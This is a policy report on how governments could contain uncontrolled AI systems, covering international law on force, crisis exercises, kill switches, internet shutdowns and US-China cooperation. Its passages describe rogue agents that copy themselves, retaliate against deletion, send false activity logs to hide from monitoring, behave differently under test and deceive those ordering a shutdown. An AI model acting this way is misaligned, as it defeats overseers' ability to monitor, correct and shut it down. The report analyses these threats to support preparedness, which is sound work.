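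The International Law Commission discusses the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to stop the oil failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Like an uncontrolled AI system, the wreck was dangerous even though no one was using it as a weapon. But the wreck was in no other state's territory and Britain could see the oil, whereas an AI system may be running in another state and pose a danger that is harder to detect.

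Necessity is harder to plead against a danger that has not yet appeared. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that necessity excused it for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. The court found that the environmental dangers were too uncertain to be imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A government that pleaded necessity to justify deleting a self-sustaining system merely because it might become dangerous would probably fail for the same reasons.

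### Self-defence against something that is not a state

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states. The two accepted exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the court held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. Buchan considers it clear that a cyber operation that makes aircraft crash is a use of force. Buchan also reports that a growing number of states would include operations whose harm is entirely online if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. None of the known 2026 break-ins came close to an armed attack.

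Article 51 of the UN Charter does not specify that the attacker must be a state. In 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state replied that such an act was lawful only if the need for self-defence was instant and overwhelming and left no choice of means. Lawyers still use his wording. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognized the right of self-defence in general terms, and many governments took this to cover attacks by terrorist groups. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In a 2004 opinion, it referred to armed attacks by one state against another, and a year later it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could justify self-defence.

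Force against a terrorist group is difficult to justify because the group is always in some state's territory. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a victim state may use force there without consent if the host state will not or cannot stop the attacks. The United States relied on this doctrine when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014, and Britain, Australia, Canada and Turkey have made similar arguments. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected. They fear that the doctrine lets powerful countries decide for themselves when weaker ones have failed, and that it widens an exception in the Charter that was meant to be narrow. Its supporters answer that without it, a victim would have to endure repeated attacks because another state did not stop them.

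The objection is stronger for AI systems. A poor country may have a foreign-owned data center but nobody who can find a hostile program in it, so "unable" could describe much of the world. Terranova (2023), in a student note on AI and the doctrine, proposes removing "unable" from the test. This would protect weak but cooperative states from attack. But if the host were willing to help and failed, the victim would have no right to use force and might have to rely on the host's consent.

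A more basic question is whether an AI system can carry out an armed attack. If Haataja is right that such software is only a tool, and nobody is using it, a blackout it causes looks more like an industrial accident than an attack. The injured state would then have to rely on necessity, which most lawyers do not accept as an excuse for using force in another state's territory. If the system itself counts as an attacker, the state could argue self-defence. A government that wants to bomb a data center therefore has a legal incentive, as well as political ones, to call the system a hostile actor.

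By October 2026, lawyers were directly addressing how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI, as in the Future of Citizenship blog post *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* ("Agreements must be kept...by AI?"). Most of the blog's posts are by Jon Simon and Heather Alexander, who warned in an earlier paper with Pinard that the law could become incoherent if it kept treating every AI system as an object. Their argument about personhood, if correct, would also weaken the view of AI as a tool in the law on force. It would not necessarily make force easier to justify, because a legal person could be taken to court as well as attacked.

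### A data center in a state that refuses to act

In the invented substation case, the abandoned trading system had copies in four countries. Suppose the copy that broke the three-day trial runs in a commercial data center in the fourth country. The injured government sends that country its logs and the server's address and asks it to disconnect the server. The host government replies that the data center is a lawful business and that it will do nothing.

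The host state has not adopted the system's conduct merely by refusing to help. Iran, by contrast, endorsed the occupation of the US embassy and used it to make demands. The host's position would be much closer to Iran's if it offered to disconnect the server in return for a trade concession.

The host state may still have broken its duty of due diligence. Like Albania in the Corfu Channel case, it cannot claim ignorance, at least once it has had time to check the logs. It could easily disconnect a single server, and the harm to the other country is serious. If the duty binds in cyberspace, this is a very clear breach. If the host is one of the states that deny the duty, it will say that it has breached nothing and that any countermeasure against it is unlawful.

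| Option | Does it require a breach by the host? | Main obstacle in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | The host has refused |
| Retorsion | No | It puts pressure on the host but does not stop the system |
| Countermeasures | Yes | The host may deny that due diligence is binding |
| Necessity | No | The injured state may have other ways to protect its grid |
| Self-defence | No, but the host must be unwilling or unable under a disputed doctrine | It is unclear whether a system with no controller can carry out an armed attack |
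| Security Council action | No | Any of the five permanent members can veto it |

Suspending the host state's landing rights would be a conventional countermeasure. Disabling the server remotely is more doubtful, because countermeasures are supposed to make the other state comply, and here the injured state would be doing what the host was obliged to do. The injured state could argue that the result is the same, because the breach ends when the server stops. Its case would be stronger if it blocked the server's connection, which it could later restore, than if it erased the server's disks.

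In *Corfu Channel*, the British navy swept the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, without Albania's permission and partly to collect evidence. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the deaths. Likewise, the fourth country's failure would not give the injured state a general license to enter that country's servers.

Necessity might excuse remote action against a server in another country if hospitals were about to lose power. The injured government would have to explain why it could not install manual switches at the substations instead. Its case would be weaker if it had ignored earlier advice to install them, or if the server were also running the host country's own hospitals.

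A missile strike would be very hard to justify, even for a government that accepts the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Self-defence must be necessary, and the strike would leave copies in three other countries that could shut down more substations. The injured government would have to show that this data center mattered, for example because it held the only key to the system's money. It would also have to show that the deaths of technicians and the loss of other customers' services were proportionate to the threat. Few blackouts would meet these conditions, and one that killed nobody almost certainly would not.

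The Security Council could avoid many of these problems. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can authorize force or order all states to disconnect the system, without first deciding whether anyone carried out an armed attack. But as Just Security notes, disputes among the major powers often keep it from acting.

### New rules or existing ones

Lawyers writing about AI agents differ on what most needs fixing. Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology executives' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. The Partnership on AI, in its Just Security article, puts more weight on existing rules that apply to any technology, and worries mainly that nobody can reliably enforce them. Kurosaki thinks governments created part of the legal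 gap themselves and could narrow it without a new treaty by changing their stated positions on sovereignty.

The data center case gives each of them some support. Existing law would be enough if the host state accepted a duty of due diligence, and it would help considerably if the main AI powers jointly stated that this duty binds them. That statement would not settle whether an AI system can carry out an armed attack, or who may act when copies are running in four countries and one of those countries refuses to cooperate. Those questions probably do need a new agreement. Without one, an injured state will have to choose a legal theory during the emergency, when it has the most reason to favor one that permits what it already wants to do.

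## What could a government do in the first days of a crisis?

Ministers facing a blackout or a port shutdown would have to decide within hours whether to disconnect networks, move troops or call a rival government, without waiting for their lawyers to agree on which state, if any, was responsible. No government has yet had to make these decisions because of an AI system that nobody controlled, so the best evidence of how officials would act comes from exercises.

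### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had a different group of players, who took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers (the Principals Committee of the National Security Council) and had to recommend a response to a crisis. The participant counts in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) add up to 50 players, including 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, but the third had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones.

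The first half of the game is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

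The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected, and the best responses to different suspects were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If AI agents were responsible, they expected to need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A president who mobilized against China in the first week and learned in the second that AI agents were responsible would have antagonized the government whose help was now most urgent.

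Fear of further attacks made this kind of mistake more likely. Players in all four runs wanted to know what might be hit next, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. Officials would therefore feel the strongest pressure to escalate when they knew least about their opponent.

The players also identified steps they would not regret, whoever was to blame. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Most of this seems right, but isolating a data center needs more caution than the label "no-regret" suggests. Hospitals may depend on that data center, and an adaptive system may retaliate, as the system in the invented substation case apparently did whenever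 a cloud provider deleted its copies.

Players in every run wanted to shut down the connected machines that were most at risk, but doubted the US government could. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with all the companies that made and operated them, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over its network. The players also lacked a good list of infrastructure to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is too general to show, for example, which pumping station to disconnect first.

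Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

### Motives, rules of engagement and a line to Beijing

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology, partly in order to communicate with them. Some suggested capturing copies of the model and studying them, either in government or with the help of AI companies. Researchers could learn a lot from a captured copy by repeatedly changing its circumstances and seeing what it did. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI models may behave differently in tests. Officials therefore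 could not assume that copies still at large would behave as the captured one did.

Players also asked for rules of engagement, which normally tell a country's forces when and how they may use force. Rules for an AI system would have to cover some unfamiliar questions, such as whether a technician who finds a copy on a hospital's server should delete it immediately or preserve it as evidence, and who can approve a measure that would also take the hospital offline. The request is sensible, because a technician cannot wait for a cabinet meeting, but Smith and colleagues do not propose any such rules.

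In all four runs, players considered international cooperation, including with China, vital against the agents. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that both governments would set up and get used to before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the channel would need equipment that did not depend on those networks.

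The players also wanted military options to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. These options could undermine the back channel. Chinese officials who saw American ships moving towards Taiwan might reasonably doubt a caller who said Washington needed their help against an AI system.

### How far to trust the exercise

Robot Insurgency was run only four times, while RAND's exercise on AI-designed viruses, described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), had ten runs and 119 participants. Every player in Robot Insurgency also represented the United States, so the exercise could not test whether China would answer the back channel or believe what it heard.

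A bigger weakness is that, after a week, the players received scripted confirmation that AI agents had carried out the attack and that nobody controlled them. Real investigators might not be able to confirm this, since even Hugging Face and OpenAI needed days to work out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would want to do once they were sure than of what they would do if their intelligence agencies still disagreed.

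The results are also limited because the agents never communicated with the players. An AI system might threaten a city, offer to restore its electricity or claim to be acting for a foreign government. The players never had to respond to anything like this, so the exercise cannot show whether officials would accept an offer from an AI system.

In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, the threat came from China, so players had a government they could accuse, deter or call. There was no such government in the second half of Robot Insurgency, which may explain why its players asked for new rules and for research into the agents' psychology. Robot Insurgency is therefore the more useful exercise for preparing for an uncontrolled AI system, even though its opponent did very little.

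An exercise can also use an AI agent as an opponent that responds to the players' moves. In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise it ran in July with members of two House of Representatives committees. The members played the U.S. government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Designers could simulate an uncontrolled AI system the same way, but they would have no past operations by such a system to train the agent on, so the results would depend heavily on the goals they gave it.

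Officials first have to agree that they are in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government funding, to carry out cyberattacks. Because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. In the second half, a model with the same abilities became available for anyone to download, and the government lost the leverage it had had over the first developer.

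Governments would find it at least as hard to agree on thresholds for an AI system acting alone as for the human attackers in the European exercises. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks do not set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so a few days of debate could leave a government with fewer measures available.

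### Cutting off an AI system

The least disruptive way to stop an AI system is for its developer or cloud provider to cut its access. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that a shutdown can affect anything from a single chip to an entire data center, and that broader measures may do more collateral damage. The organization that controls the switch may not have built the AI system. Officials therefore need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

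*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, lists the options in order, ending with the least precise and most costly. The table is adapted from that list, but the row on closing services and the column on harm to others are this report's inferences.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How it could fail | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
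| End the system's runs and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has copies or credentials they do not know about | Usually little |
| Close the services it is attacking | The owners of those services | It moves to other targets | Users lose the service |
| Switch off the servers | Data center operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is itself compromised | Other customers of the data center go offline |
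| Block its network connections | Internet providers and exchanges | They miss one route | Everyone who shares those connections is cut off |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or grid operator | Backup generators keep the servers running | Neighbors on the same supply may lose power |

The first measure was enough in some of the best-documented incidents of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of OpenAI's runs ended, and the UK AI Security Institute quickly contained its own incident. In both cases, the organization running the agents also controlled most of the computers the agents needed.

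Colgan and colleagues invent a case in which this would not work. A mid-sized firm licenses an AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments it describes as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false activity logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot shut down the adapted version because it does not control the machines. The firm cannot simply cancel the agent's credentials, because the agent has created more and nobody has a full list.

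In this case, officials would at least know which building's power to cut. Colgan and colleagues think cutting power is most useful in cases like this, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. It is unlikely to work if the system can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. The system could move to many places, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

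Cutting the electricity might not stop the servers, even if the agent stayed on them. In two recent events, data centers lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Engineers would also have to disable the generators and batteries, which probably means entering the building. If they can get inside, they may be able to switch off only the servers the agent is using.

An AI system could also cause several of these measures to fail at once. It might deceive the person who would order a shutdown, or corrupt the computers that would carry out the order. If four safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is one in 10,000. The chance could be much higher against an opponent that is trying to defeat all of them, so a government should not rely much on having many safeguards. At least one should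 work without the network the AI system is using.

### Measures with global reach

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The following month, Vermeer (2025), who co-wrote the exercise, examined the extreme end of that range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. They were meant for use against an AI system that had spread around the world, or soon would, and that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

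A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Nobody knows how well a pulse would disable an AI system, because shielding varies widely between buildings and devices, and the only way to find out would be to set off a real pulse. Data centers may be better shielded than most buildings. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The damage to power and communications might hinder people's response more than it hindered the AI system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

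A pulse attack is therefore nearly useless in practice. If officials know where the important servers are, they can cut the power there and do much less harm. Otherwise, they would be crippling whole countries in the hope of hitting the right machines.

Shutting down the internet would be intended to stop an AI system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three approaches:

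- Disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
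- Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and private and satellite links would still carry some traffic.

Any of these measures, if it worked, would also disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of factories and utilities. It would contain the AI system without destroying it, and people would then have to find and delete the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate their work. A temporary shutdown might still be worthwhile if engineers already knew where most of the copies were and needed a few hours to remove them.

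The remaining option is to use specialized AI against the uncontrolled system. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same computers and use up the processing power that the hostile system needed. Another would hunt down and delete the system's copies. To compete, a hunter might need as much independence as its opponent, which could make it impossible to control. It would have an important advantage in computing power, because a government could give it entire data centers while the hostile system had to steal what it used.

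Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. The 2026 break-ins support both parts of that judgment. They showed that AI agents can get into other organizations' computers, as a hunter would have to, but also that agents can escape from tests their developers thought were secure. A government that released a hunter could therefore end up with a second system it could not stop.

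All three options look poor, and Vermeer concludes that prevention and planning with other countries matter more. The comparison leaves out ordinary local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, because they would not reach the whole world. Governments would probably try many of these measures together before anything global, and Vermeer argues that preparing them with partners in advance could let governments act locally, quickly and in coordination.

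### The powers governments have now

According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state authorities in the US could currently cut off an AI system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time.

The main federal emergency power over electricity is meant to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants or transmission facilities during a war or emergency. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that some of the department's emergency orders in 2026 allowed grid operators to make data centers switch to their own backup generators, to relieve the grid during heat waves. By July the operators had not needed to use this authority. The orders would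 be little use against an AI system because they are designed to keep the data centers running.

American lawmakers have proposed more direct powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that followed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). This would help if a company could stop its system but refused or hesitated. It would help much less with the abandoned trading system in the substation case, which has no owner left to receive the order.

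In November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warned that three proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law, left unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone had tested the procedure. In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) had raised similar doubts about earlier proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calling it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The same month, Colgan and colleagues objected that proposals focused on who should decide and neglected how to carry out the decision. That problem is harder to fix by legislation, because Congress can name an official to give the order, but someone still has to find the servers, reach the operator at night and know how to disable the generators.

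*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The government does have general emergency powers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies or communications. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister have telecommunications services suspended or restricted to protect public safety. These powers seem broad enough to disconnect a data center in Britain, if ministers can agree that an emergency exists.

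The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, which might stop a company from selling it but would not switch off a copy already running on someone else's servers. National governments hold most of the powers to seize equipment or cut connections in an emergency. If copies were running in six member states, officials might need six sets of orders, and judging by the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each government could take some time to decide it needed one.

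China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications in particular regions during major public security incidents, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The authorities kept most of Xinjiang offline for about ten months after riots there in 2009. They could probably isolate a region faster than American officials could, but they would first have to find out which region the AI system was running in, and copies abroad would be unaffected.

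## Would rival states cooperate against an uncontrolled AI system?

If Beijing cut off a Chinese province to stop an AI system, copies could still be running in California, and American officials would face the same problem with copies in China. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a channel to Beijing partly for this reason. Whether either government would be honest over such a channel would depend on what it stood to gain by helping and whether it believed that nobody controlled the system.

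### A game between two rivals

Suppose an AI system has copies in two rival states, A and B. Each state can either share what it knows and act jointly against the copies, or hold back. A state that holds back while the other shares learns about its rival's defences and can pursue other aims while the rival's engineers are busy. The numbers in this table are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

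| | B shares and acts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A shares and acts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A holds back | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Exploiting the other state brings a payoff of only 3, because the surviving copies will later harm the exploiter too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. A does best by sharing if it expects B to share, and by holding back if it expects B to hold back.

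Trust is therefore enough for A to share, but it has to be fairly strong. If *p* is the probability that B shares, A can expect 4*p* from sharing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from holding back, so sharing is better only if *p* is above two thirds.

If exploiting the other state brings 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by holding back whatever the other does, so both hold back and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by sharing. Trust no longer solves the problem, because even if A were certain that B would share, A would still gain by holding back.

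Doubt about who controls the system can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody controls it, exploiting B is worth 3 to A, as before. But B might secretly be directing the system, and would then "share" by admitting this and calling it off. A would have no surviving copies to fear, and B's records would show A how B's cyber weapons work. Say that exploiting B is worth 6 in that case. If A puts the probability that nobody controls the system at *q*, exploiting B is worth 3*q* + 6(1 − *q*) on average. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *q* falls below two thirds. At 90%, exploiting B is worth 3.3 and the game is still a stag hunt, while at 50% it is worth 4.5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

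If the two uncertainties are independent, A should share only if *p* × *q* is above two thirds. A government that is 90% sure that nobody controls the system needs to be about 74% sure that its rival will share. If it is only 70% sure that nobody controls the system, it needs to be about 95% sure that its rival will share. The investigators at the fictional port put the chance that their rival was innocent at 57%, so on these numbers their government should not have shared even if it had been certain that the rival would.

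Two states can fail to cooperate even if neither has anything to hide, because each may suspect the other. Suspicion by one state is enough to stop cooperation, because its rival will expect it to hold back and will hold back too.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses similar games to model the race between the United States and China to build AI as broadly capable as people. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Adding new superweapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Adding risks that both sides share, such as misaligned systems, could make cooperation possible. The paper is about a race, not an escaped system, but as in the stag hunt, a state has less to gain from exploiting its rival if the danger will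 reach it too.

### What each side would gain and fear

The best reason for rival states to cooperate is that none of them can delete every copy of the system alone. In the substation case, engineers in all four countries would do best to delete the copies within the same minute, before the system could retaliate, so they would first have to exchange lists of servers.

Such a list shows a rival what a government's monitoring can detect and, by its gaps, what the monitoring misses. Arms control poses a related problem. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI overlap so much that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

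Even talks about safety can reveal a state's strengths and weaknesses to its rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued such talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has as good a reason to say little in these talks as Washington has to attend them.

A government may also hope to capture the system. A working copy could reveal software flaws that nobody else knows about, or have skills that the state's own laboratories lack. If officials kept one copy on an offline computer and reported that they had deleted every copy on their territory, a rival state would have no reliable way to check.

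Requests for help can also be tricks. A state might ask a rival to disconnect forty servers in order to stop the rival's own research, or send it a detection program that contains spyware. Limited exchanges would achieve less than full cooperation, but they would reduce this danger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For example, each government could send a few server addresses for the other to check on its own networks.

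### States that shelter or use the system

Two great powers could cooperate fully and still fail to stop the system if a third state kept it running. That state might want the money the system earns or its access to foreign networks. It would also have less to fear from the system if its own power and water supplies hardly depended on computer networks.

Governments have long sheltered armed groups for similar reasons, and outside pressure has sometimes made them stop. Syria sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdish armed group PKK, for almost two decades, then made him leave in October 1998 after Turkey threatened war. Libya surrendered two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing in 1999, after seven years of UN sanctions. In both cases, other governments could confirm that the men had left. But a state that claimed to have expelled an AI system could keep a copy. Foreign governments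 would do better to demand something they can observe, such as inspectors in a data center or a cut in its electricity supply.

A host has more power over an AI system than most sponsors have over an armed group, because it can switch off the servers. The host loses much of that power once the system has copies elsewhere. If the host gives the system tasks, it starts to become the system's principal.

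Other governments may be unable to tell whether the system has a sponsor. American policy on foreign cybercriminal groups offers one way to handle that doubt. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that will let approved companies conduct cyber operations against these groups under federal control. The companies may treat a group as a criminal target unless intelligence agencies clearly show that it has ties to a foreign government. A similar rule for AI systems would avoid blaming states on weak evidence, but it could also lead a private company to attack a government operation.

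### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states restrain each other through threats rather than trust. The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that races to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endanger everyone if it does not. The paper argues that rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is complete, and that a state that expects this has less reason to start.

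Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain this ladder to one another, build large data centers far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. They would also allow inspections, perhaps by AI programs that report only whether a site is complying, so that no one mistakenly sabotages an ordinary commercial service.

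Several essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues point to problems with this. Karl Mueller notes that many attacks on AI projects could remain covert, and a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. This supports the claim that sabotage is easy, but it also means that little would deter states from sabotaging projects that were not dangerous. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons. James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make that possible, but Mueller observes that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Inspections would also face the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

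The proposal is also mainly a way to prevent an uncontrolled system, since sabotaging the original project will not remove copies that have already spread to other countries.

Inspections could make states less likely to blame an uncontrolled system on a rival. They would help a state show that it had lost control, because foreign experts would already know what it had been building. Widespread sabotage could make states more likely to blame a rival. Suppose that stray AI systems cause three unexplained data center failures for every one that a rival causes. A government that suffers such a failure can be 75% confident that no rival was behind it, which is enough to make the game above a stag hunt. If sabotage becomes three times as common, that confidence falls to 50%, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

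Under MAIM, a state that loses control of a system also has a reason to keep quiet about it, because loss of control is one of the dangers that would justify an attack on its data centers. A government can start sabotage on its own, but inspections require an agreement, so sabotage would probably come first. States would then be likely to blame each other more and warn each other later.

### When a military cyber agent escapes

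*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives two reasons why states might build AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations on their own. The agents could threaten a rival's electricity, fuel and water, which is a powerful means of coercion. They could also retaliate after an attack had killed a country's leaders or cut it off from the internet, which would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Governments afraid of falling behind might deploy such agents before testing them fully.

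Unlike an uncontrolled drone, a cyber agent would not eventually run out of fuel. It could copy itself, or spread parts of its model across many machines so that losing a few would not stop it. Dubber and Lazar acknowledged that running a large model this way would be slow and unreliable with current technology. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent, and judged that such agents were weakest at deciding what to do inside a network. That weakness is less reassuring since the Hugging Face attack.

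Governments are moving closer to using such agents. According to a Just Security article, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 for work on classified systems, and reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. An agent ordered to attack real targets could start a military confrontation if its operators lost control of it. The article recommends testing agents on simulated networks first, making sure they can be shut down, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

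An escape of this kind would be especially hard for rivals to handle together. The victim would find a foreign government's weapon in its power grid, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim to have lost control. Only the builder would know the agent's instructions and weaknesses, and explaining them would reveal which networks it had planned to attack. It might also have to disclose secret software flaws, which lose their value once the other side can fix them. For the same reason, Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could verify a ban on these weapons.

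A government that insists on building such agents could at least prepare a file to hand over in an emergency, containing a way to recognize copies of the agents and a command to stop them. If the victim's engineers saw the command work, that would be better evidence of good faith than an apology, but it would also confirm who had built the weapon.

### The channels that exist in late 2026

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph runner, according to a 2024 Lawfare article that proposed a similar hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents.

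The United States and China agreed to AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and had held the first by late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). President Xi's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But both governments announced a continuing dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

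EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The word "major" could exclude many operations. For example, a cyber agent that quietly enters a power company's network might not count until it cuts off the power.

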